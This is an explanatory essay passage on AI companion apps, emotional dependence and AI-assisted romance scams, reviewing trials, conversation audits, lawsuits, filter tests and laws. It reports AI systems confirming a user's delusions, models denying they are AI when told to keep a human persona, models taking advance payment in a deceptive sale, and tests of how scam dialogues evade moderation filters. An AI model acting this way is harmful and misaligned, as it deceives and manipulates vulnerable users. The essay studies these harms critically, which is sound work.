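The same research group has also found that AI companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. In one earlier study, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is long enough to show that the comfort is real, but not whether people come to depend on it or see less of their friends.

In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The analysis covered 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The others dropped out or broke rules such as the one against missing three days in a row, so the results describe people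 who were willing to keep going.

On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no group without one to compare them with, and either change could have come from the holidays or the weather.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end of the month. For each standard deviation of extra daily use, they scored 0.10 points higher on a five-point scale of emotional dependence and 0.03 points higher on a four-point scale of loneliness, after adjusting for their earlier scores. News stories about heavy use causing loneliness greatly overstate this evidence, because the differences are small and nobody was assigned to use the chatbot heavily. A bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the extra conversations.

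The randomised comparisons are better evidence about design, and in them friendlier designs were not consistently more addictive. People given the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed. But at the same amount of use, they were less dependent on it than the people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but also less dependent. The advantages of a voice faded among heavy users.

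*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept relying on AI companionship tended to have lower well-being, and less contact with other people appeared to account for the link. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero, and the main results held when the researchers excluded those 108 people.

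A year is a realistic length for a relationship with a companion app, but this study wasn't randomised, so it can't show cause and effect. The researchers also lost almost two thirds of their participants and had to correct for that statistically. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) could test cause and effect because it randomly assigned people to either Replika or word games, but it lasted three weeks. Few people would agree to be randomly assigned to a year with or without an AI partner, so long studies will probably remain observational and randomised ones short.

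### Wanting it more while liking it less

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to showing how attachment could work against someone. The researchers gave different participants five versions of the same Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to openly expressing interest in a relationship. They created these versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait, rather than by asking the model to be friendly.

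In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people were tiring of the warm versions and getting used to the cold ones. As the weeks passed, people felt less understood, but they also became sadder about each week's conversations ending, and their sadness increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. By the end, people who had used those versions were also almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

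In gambling, enjoyment often fades while the pull grows. The excitement of a friendship can wear off too, but friends normally come to understand each other better. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so some of it may just be sadness that something was ending. At the close of the study, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, which suggests that the farewells in the companion apps are real goodbyes.

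Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm, relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this worrying pattern. Working back from their figures gives about 25% of people with the warm versions and 21% with the cold ones, so most people who showed the pattern would have done so anyway, perhaps because daily ratings fluctuate. The gap was wider, roughly 27% compared with 18%, between people whose warm model talked about feelings, the combination a companion app offers, and people whose cold model talked about politics.

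After a month, people who used the warm and cold versions of the model had similar levels of depression, anxiety, loneliness and general well-being. People who discussed their feelings did slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who debated government policy. Companion companies should worry most that a month of pleasant, supportive conversation with a relationship-seeking model produced no benefit the researchers could detect, even though people wanted more of it.

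The appeal also peaked at moderate warmth. The warmest version put people off, and they became most attached to the one halfway between it and the unaltered model. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models were becoming more relationship-seeking, with the typical 2025 release a bit over halfway to that peak. A company that trained on what people like in a single conversation would tend to move towards that peak, because warmth appeals most at first.

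### Counting conversations instead of people

These trials used volunteers who talked for as long as they were asked to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked instead at ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude is a general assistant, but some people use it as a companion. A language model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

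About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a typical case, a user believed the government was following them, and Claude told them they were right. The study found clearer signs of harm, such as users adopting a false belief and acting on it, in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Around 8% of conversations about users' relationships had moderate or severe potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

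The 1 in 1,300 is a rate of potential harm, not actual harm, because the model that did the rating couldn't see whether a user believed what Claude told them. The ratings are also approximate. The researchers report that over 95% were within one level of a human's judgment, but the scale had only four levels, and confusing "moderate" with "severe" would make a big difference to such a rare category.

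The study rated every conversation separately, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in relationships. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, someone who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would average about 0.4 severe ones a year. If these were spread at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If they were concentrated in people who each had 40 a year, only 1% of users would be affected, but those people would hear their delusions confirmed almost every week. A more careful model would help in the first case, while the second requires someone to notice that a particular person is in trouble.

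The second is probably closer to the truth. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually got worse as a conversation went on, with the user seeking agreement, getting it and building on it. They could not tell whether the user returned the next day and carried on from there.

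Reviewing conversations one at a time also hides anything that depends on timing. If an app mentions the woman's mother only on evenings when her subscription is about to run out, each conversation might seem like a thoughtful response to her loss. Somebody would have to compare six months of conversations with the billing dates to see the pattern.

The study found one sign of longer relationships. Some users who treated Claude as a romantic partner kept "memory files" of names, anniversaries and shared history, and put them into new conversations to continue the relationship. A scam worker uses a victim's chat log in the same way, but here the attached person controlled the record. These users wanted continuity enough to create it themselves, so removing memory from a product wouldn't necessarily end the attachment.

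Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations that the study flagged, including those in which they had adopted false beliefs. People can be satisfied with a conversation when they don't know they have been misled. Ratings were lower than average only when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it.

### What the lawsuits allege

Researchers usually can't get one person's entire history with an agent or the company's internal reasons for its design, but courts can ask for both. Several cases depend on long or intimate use.

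Megan Garcia of Florida brought the best-known lawsuit against Character.AI after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. She blamed his death on his long, intimate conversations with the app's characters. Harrison Dupré reports that the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on whether the conversations caused his death.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes passages of the complaint that became public in October 2026, in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. The conversations date from 2025. Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing like the company's generally pauses private lawsuits against it. States can usually go on enforcing their laws,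 but they may find little money left to collect.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new lawsuits against the company from two days in October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider similar claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent.

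Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, and its partners represent the individuals who brought four of the October cases, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old. The group expects the four cases to join a California proceeding that already combines many of its earlier lawsuits. In another 2026 case, described in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death.

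In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In their complaint, they allege that OpenAI designed features of ChatGPT to create dependence, including humanlike warmth, flattery, and a memory that stored personal details. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT, and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times.

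Both sides could be describing the same logs accurately. An agent can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still be the one someone prefers to talk to. Showing that memory contributed is much harder than showing that a single reply was dangerous, because the plaintiffs would have to find replies that depended on something the agent had stored and argue that he would have acted differently without them.

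Most of the allegations in these cases don't describe manipulation in the sense of an agent steering someone towards what its operator wants, since no company gains from a user's death. The states' theory is that OpenAI wanted engagement and that the way it got engagement led to the harm. Evidence for that would have to come from the company's own files, such as records of an A/B test in which staff saw dependence rising and released the version anyway.

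### How much of this is about memory

Of all these studies, only the trial by Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to a model with or without memory. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory answered 84 out of 100 on average, and the others answered 33. But memory moved people only 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, while a relationship-seeking manner moved them more than 14. Memory also made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, compared with 11 points for the relationship-seeking manner, and it had no effect on participants' health.

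Among people whose model had no memory, those given a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised than those given a cold one. An operator may therefore be able to make users feel known without knowing anything about them, at least for the first month.

The other findings are good reasons to worry about companion apps, but they would apply almost as well to an app that didn't remember users between conversations. The audit of goodbyes used new accounts or fresh chats, so the apps had no earlier conversations to draw on. The trial by MIT and OpenAI is about voices, topics and heavy use, and the survey of Character.AI users is about long-term reliance on a companion.

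No published study has tested an agent that has talked with someone for months and uses what it has learned about them when they try to leave. Such an agent would have more material for making the person feel guilty than one had after a 15-minute chat. An operator could easily test this by letting the agent use its memory in half of its farewells, and some may have already done so without publishing the result.

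Attachment alone isn't evidence of manipulation. People become attached to good doctors and to their dogs, and they are sad when those relationships end. An app uses attachment against its user when it invokes the attachment to talk the user out of a decision they have made, such as going to bed or cancelling. One way to judge a reply is to ask whether it would still work if the user knew why the agent had chosen it. "I know Sundays are hard, sleep well" would still work, but a mention of the user's mother, chosen because it keeps people online for another four minutes, would not.

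## Whether filters, refusals and disclosure rules can stop it

Most of the safety tools that developers add to language models can't determine why an agent chose a message. A filter that checks each message separately works when a single message contains the harm, such as a threat or a demand for gift cards. But in the Hook and Line stages of a romance-baiting scam, nearly every message would be welcome from a real friend. The harm comes from the false identity, the purpose, and the request for money weeks later, none of which a filter can detect in a message like "did you sleep all right?"

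### Three filters and 250 invented courtships

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers can attach to an agent: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons, they used dialogues written by GPT-4.1 instead of sending real victims' chats to these services. GPT-4.1 wrote 250 romance-baiting dialogues, 250 tax scams, 250 online shopping scams and 250 ordinary chats. Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day, and three experts on romance-baiting scams reviewed 40% of these dialogues. A dialogue counted as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

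| Dialogues | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI Moderation | Flagged by Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the romance-baiting flags was a true detection. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that innocent content had triggered the filters. In one case, OpenAI's tool classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

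OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to catch abusive language, so it isn't surprising that both tools also missed every tax scam. Llama Guard 3 is a fairer test because its categories include non-violent crimes. It caught almost all the tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands, but it flagged none of the kind messages sent over a week.

The length of the dialogues, rather than partial detection of manipulation, could explain why OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of them. Each dialogue had about 280 turns, so a filter that misfired at random once in 1,350 turns would flag about 19% of them. False alarms would also be a problem in a real relationship, where a filter would check thousands of messages and could flag a harmless joke.

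The dialogues ended before the Sinker, so the test doesn't show what the filters would do once somebody mentioned a trading platform. It also didn't include a capable model that could read the whole week of dialogue at once. GPT-4.1 did check the dialogues for the scam's typical tactics, which suggests that a model can find them if it is told what to look for. But GPT-4.1 had written those dialogues to contain the tactics, which would probably be harder to find in real conversations.

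### Refusing a scam and admitting to being an AI

The same researchers tested whether models would admit to being AI. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions from their trust experiment, which included keeping up a human identity. They asked each model five direct questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each in separate sessions. The models did not admit to being AI in any of the 300 answers.

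*Cheap Date?*, the simulation from December 2026, seems to point the other way, because the frontier models' safety features held up.

The age of the models probably explains part of the difference. The disclosure test used models from 2024 and early 2025, and developers can improve refusals between versions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that newer GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization. However, Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, so newer models don't always refuse more often. The flagship models in Wynne's tests also all hid that they were AI when told to.

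The researchers' request probably matters more. A model can have innocent reasons to play a human, such as a game or a language lesson, and the other person may know that it is software. In *Cheap Date?*, the agent had to lead a stranger from a dating service to an email requesting money, so the victim and the loss were easier to see.

*I Do Intend to Deliver*, the marketplace study with the free garden furniture, shows how much this matters, because the seller's instructions described an ordinary sale with a delivery fee and never used the word "scam". The table covers six of the ten models, with 120 conversations each, and omits a few conversations that ended in other ways.

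| Model | Refused, or stopped selling to warn the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |

Buyers paid Kimi K3 in advance four times as often as they paid Opus 5.5, but Opus would look less safe if only refusals were counted. Opus usually kept talking to the buyer but let them pay when the furniture arrived, which protected them as well as a refusal would have.

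Recognising the scam didn't always stop a model either. In 472 conversations, the seller treated the sale as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and in 133 of those the buyer still paid in advance. The models tended to consider their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. Sonnet reasoned that the sale was legitimate because it intended to deliver, although it had no furniture or van.

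Some models treated the task as role-play, so they might behave differently with a real buyer. The request was also ambiguous, because an honest person could give furniture away and charge for delivery. That ambiguity makes the result relevant here, because to a model the Line looks more like the furniture sale than like an email asking for a bank transfer. Senior staff usually handle the Sinker, so the request for money may never reach a model that helps a worker write affectionate messages. Claude likewise had no access to the charges on the fraudulent dating apps.

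*Cheap Date?* is therefore good evidence that frontier models resist running a whole romance scam when someone simply asks them to. It is weaker evidence about gangs that try to get round the safeguards, because the researchers did not try this, as EconoTimes notes. The researchers also ran each model only ten times. A model that would complete the scam in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance of failing all ten, though this is unlikely to have happened with every frontier model.

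### Models that no company controls

In *Cheap Date?*, all the agents that reached the bank transfer request ran on open models. A gang that runs such a model on its own computers decides which filters to use, and it can keep using an old version after the developer releases a safer one.

Open models can have some safeguards. Meta's Muse Spark Open broke off the sale to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. But the gang chooses which model to use, and Kimi K3 took the money much more often.

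Safeguards in closed models still help, because many gangs use ChatGPT and would have to spend time and money to switch. They may not have to spend much, though, since mid-sized open models are already cheap enough for the work. Anyone trying to protect the victims of gangs that use open models has to look at the accounts, conversations and payments around the model.

### Following the whole relationship

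Gressel and colleagues propose long-horizon detection, which means assessing how a relationship develops over many sessions. It could track, for example, intimacy that grows very quickly and then gives way to talk of money. OpenAI lists other signs from the Poipet network, including promises of guaranteed returns, instructions to keep a conversation secret and requests for screenshots of transfers. An early move to a private messaging app is another possible sign.

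Many honest couples fall in love quickly or discuss money, so a detector has to consider the combination and order of such behaviors. Nothing is obviously wrong if two people fall in love in a week and discuss a mortgage a year later, but someone should probably intervene if one of them declares love on day 6, asks for secrecy on day 9 and recommends a trading platform on day 12.

In a companion app, a detector would need to look for different patterns, such as emotional messages that cluster around billing dates, or painful memories that the agent brings up more often when someone tries to leave. The operator has the records to check for these patterns but may profit from them, so an outside auditor's findings would be more convincing.

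The available systems are more modest. Tan, See and Kok (2025) developed a framework for messaging apps that uses language models to predict a scammer's replies and explain the danger to the user. If the other person's next message resembles the prediction, the user has reason to be suspicious. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot for Line, an Asian messaging app, that identifies which stage a romance scam has reached and offers advice. Google's Messages app has also checked some conversations with unknown senders for scams since 2025, and does so on the phone itself.

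These tools look at conversations instead of isolated messages, which is an improvement. Following a relationship for months is harder, partly because it requires access to the whole record. Transcripts from CHATTERBOX, the system that posed as a victim, could help train detectors because the scammers in them were real. But the victims were software, so a detector couldn't learn from the transcripts how a person changes over weeks of courtship.

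Usually, nobody except the victim has the whole record.

| Who could run a detector | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text that users or operators send to the model | Payments, adverts and messages written without the model |
| Dating or social platform | First contact, and complaints from other users | The conversation after it moves elsewhere |
| Encrypted messaging service | Account activity and users' reports | What the messages contain |
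| Bank | Payments | The relationship that led to them |
| Software on the victim's phone | Messages on that phone | What the scammer sends to other people |

A bank can stop a payment, but it has little evidence that the payment is fraudulent. SecurityBrief UK points out that victims often authorise the payments themselves, so a transfer can look like normal account activity. Scammers may also ask for small amounts at first and gradually ask for more. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund many victims of authorised fraud, up to £85,000, which gives them a reason to look for early signs. The scheme doesn't cover money that victims send to a cryptocurrency account they control, even if they then send it to a scammer.

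### One million friendships

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose a platform hosts a million friendships between people who met online, and one in 1,000 is a romance-baiting scam. A detector that catches 90% of the scams and wrongly flags 0.4% of the honest friendships would flag 900 scams and about 4,000 honest friendships. Two of the filters wrongly flagged ordinary chats at that 0.4% rate, though for each filter that was only one chat out of 250.

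The share of alarms that are correct is

bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

where b is the share of friendships that are scams, s is the share of scams that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest friendships that it wrongly flags. Here it catches 900 of the 1,000 scams and raises 3,996 false alarms, so only about 18% of its alarms are correct.

Repeated checks produce more false alarms. If the detector examines each friendship once a week for eight weeks, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 3.2% of the honest friendships, or roughly 31,500, at least once. Real mistakes wouldn't be independent, because the same affectionate couple might set off the detector every week, but the number of honest friendships flagged would still grow.

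The detector could wait until someone mentions an investment. If it then caught only 80% of the scams but wrongly flagged just 0.02% of the honest friendships, it would raise 800 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. But the warning would come after weeks of trust-building, when the victim may be more inclined to believe the scammer than the software.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A private note on someone's phone suggesting that they never send money to a person they haven't met does little harm if it is wrong. Wrongly suspending an account could cut a lonely person off from a real friend. A sensible system would therefore give gentle warnings early and block accounts or delay payments only on stronger evidence.

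Privacy is a more serious problem. To follow a relationship, software has to process months of intimate messages, and it might infer that a person is lonely and recently bereaved and has savings, which is information a scammer would pay for. Running the detector on each person's phone avoids collecting the messages in one place, but then it can't detect that the same "engineer" is courting 200 other people.

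### Sharing signals between companies

Companies can find that engineer without reading everyone's messages if they share information about accounts, phone numbers, websites and payment addresses. After WhatsApp's tip about the Poipet network, OpenAI banned the accounts, shared indicators of the network's activity with industry partners and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return.

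Sharing information between companies helps because a scam leaves traces in several places. A dating platform might notice the false profile, a model developer might see the translated messages, and a bank might recognise the account that receives the money. Each signal may be too weak to act on alone. A phone number linked to three complaints and a fake trading site is much better evidence of a scam than a daily "good morning, dear" message.

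These connections also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels someone a scammer, that person could lose several accounts at once without knowing where the error began. Companies need a way to correct shared records and should delete outdated signals, since phone numbers pass to new owners.

Bans are also a limited punishment. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people who run these scams. A gang that loses its accounts but keeps its managers, money and workers can start again, though it must buy new identities and may lose contact with some victims.

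### Memory that users can inspect and delete

Users of lawful products can protect themselves by looking at what the agent remembers, which scam victims can't do. If the bereaved woman opens her companion app's memory page and finds an entry about her mother, she can delete it, or at least know why the agent keeps mentioning her mother.

However, a memory page that lists facts about a user may not show what matters most. An app would probably display the fact that "her mother died in September". The observation that "she answers within a minute when we mention her mother" is more useful to someone who wants to sell her a subscription, and it may be stored in a separate analytics system. A memory page also won't normally show the strategy weights that a sales agent such as MERIT keeps, or the A/B tests used to decide when to send a message.

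Deletion has limits too. Agents often fail to forget a fact when someone asks them to in conversation. A button that erases the database entry should be more reliable, but it doesn't undo any training on the conversation the entry came from, or stop the woman from telling the agent about her mother again.

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, ask it to erase the data in many circumstances, and object to its use for direct marketing. If they object to marketing, the company must comply. The woman could therefore let her app use its memory of her mother's death to comfort her, but forbid the company to use it in a renewal offer. She would find it hard to check that the company had complied unless it recorded which stored facts went into each message.

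Some people want agents to remember them, such as the users who kept "memory files" to continue a relationship with Claude. Control over how an operator uses a memory would suit them better than a rule that made every agent forget. None of these rights helps the victim of a scam compound, who doesn't know that the scammers have a file on them and has nobody to send a request to.

### What the law covers

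Several newer laws deal with companion apps by name, while the broadest protections come from general rules on manipulation and unfair trading.

| Law | In force from | Does it reach conduct over many sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Mostly no; the reminders follow days and hours of use |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Mostly no; the reminders follow hours of use |
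| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Yes, if the harm is significant |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | No; it requires disclosure at the first interaction |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 5 | Long established | Yes, case by case |
| China's rules on humanlike AI services | July 2026 | Yes |
| Washington State's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Partly, and mainly for minors |

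New York and California both define an AI companion partly by its ability to sustain a relationship. New York's definition includes keeping information from earlier sessions to personalise later ones. Memory therefore helps determine which products the laws cover, but neither law restricts how operators may use it.

New York's law requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't talking to a human, and to repeat this every three hours if the interaction continues. The opening notice is required only once a day. California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person might think the companion was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires the agent to remind them every three hours that it is AI and to suggest a break. Both laws require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

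The three-hour reminders suit a teenager who talks to an app all night better than someone with a steady habit. A woman who talks to her companion for 20 minutes every evening spends about 120 hours a year with it but never reaches the three-hour mark. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, which could have covered manipulation spread over many sessions, but legislators removed that provision. Californians can sue over violations that injure them, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

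Both states exempt ordinary customer service bots. Their laws would not normally cover an AI insurance agent that remembers ten years of haggling with a customer, even if it held more information about that customer than a companion app did.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the definition of manipulation used here. It prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, where this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A recital in the Act's explanatory text includes harms that build up over time, so an operator couldn't escape the prohibition simply by showing that each message was harmless.

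The other conditions are harder to meet. Losing a pension is clearly a significant harm, but paying for one more month of a subscription probably isn't. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it isn't clear that a recent bereavement counts. A regulator would need records of how the system behaved over months to prove that a technique had changed someone's decision.

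The simpler Article 50 requires providers to design systems that talk with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It would cover the fraudulent dating apps if they operated in Europe, but an agent could disclose that it is AI and then exploit someone's grief for a year without breaching it.

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of customer agents. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. A small loss to many people can count as substantial, so this law might cover the badly timed renewal offer that Article 5 probably wouldn't.

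The FTC has started to gather the evidence it would need to act. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion products make money from engagement and use information from conversations. These orders are part of a study and don't forbid anything. The same month, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. That case concerned web pages, but a company would have trouble arguing that the same conduct became fair when an agent did it in conversation.

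Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026, deals more directly with the tactics seen in companion apps. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as simulating distress or guilt when the user wants to leave. It also covers some techniques that work between sessions, such as prompting a child to return for companionship. Adults get disclosure and self-harm protections, but this requirement doesn't cover them, so the bereaved woman's companion could still tell her how lonely it will be without her.

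China's rules cover adults as well. They prohibit services from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions and from fostering dependence that damages users' real relationships. Dependence develops over many sessions, so an operator has to consider the user's relationship with the service to comply. Someone also has to decide when attachment has become dependence, and a company that monitors users closely enough to tell will learn a great deal about them.

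### When people already know

Disclosure should help most when someone believes that an agent is human. Most participants in the week-long trust experiment could pick out the AI partner once they knew there was one. The title of CNA's *They did actually feel real* (2026) quotes one reaction to the fraudulent dating apps aimed at Americans. Users of those apps might also have behaved differently if each persona had been labeled as AI.

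The operators who most need to disclose that they use AI are the least likely to obey a disclosure rule. California has banned some deceptive uses of bots in sales since 2019, but a China-based studio still advertised its AI personas to Americans as people. A rule for model developers could do more if it required their models to answer honestly when someone sincerely asks whether they're talking to a human. But it wouldn't bind a gang using an open model, and it might be hard to tell a sincere question from one asked as part of a game.

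Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could also give their partner a small test that is easy for people but hard for models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks. Such tests go out of date as models improve. They also don't protect users when the partner is a trafficked worker, who would pass and could then carry on with the scam.

There is good evidence that knowing a companion app is AI isn't enough to protect users from manipulation. Many people in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached to something they knew was a model. The goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested also worked on people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, so a reminder would have told neither group anything new.

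Scam victims can also stay attached despite their doubts. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, an American woman who waited at an airport for her boyfriend Donnie to arrive. They had never met or spoken on the phone, and part of her knew that he wouldn't come. Hours later he wrote that he was stuck and in danger, and asked her for money again.

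Booth's story shows that people can love someone they suspect, although one case can't show how often this happens, and nothing in her story suggests that Donnie was an AI. A label might have warned her in the first week, before she cared about him. By the time she was waiting for his flight, a delay on the bank transfer would probably have protected her better than another reason to doubt him.
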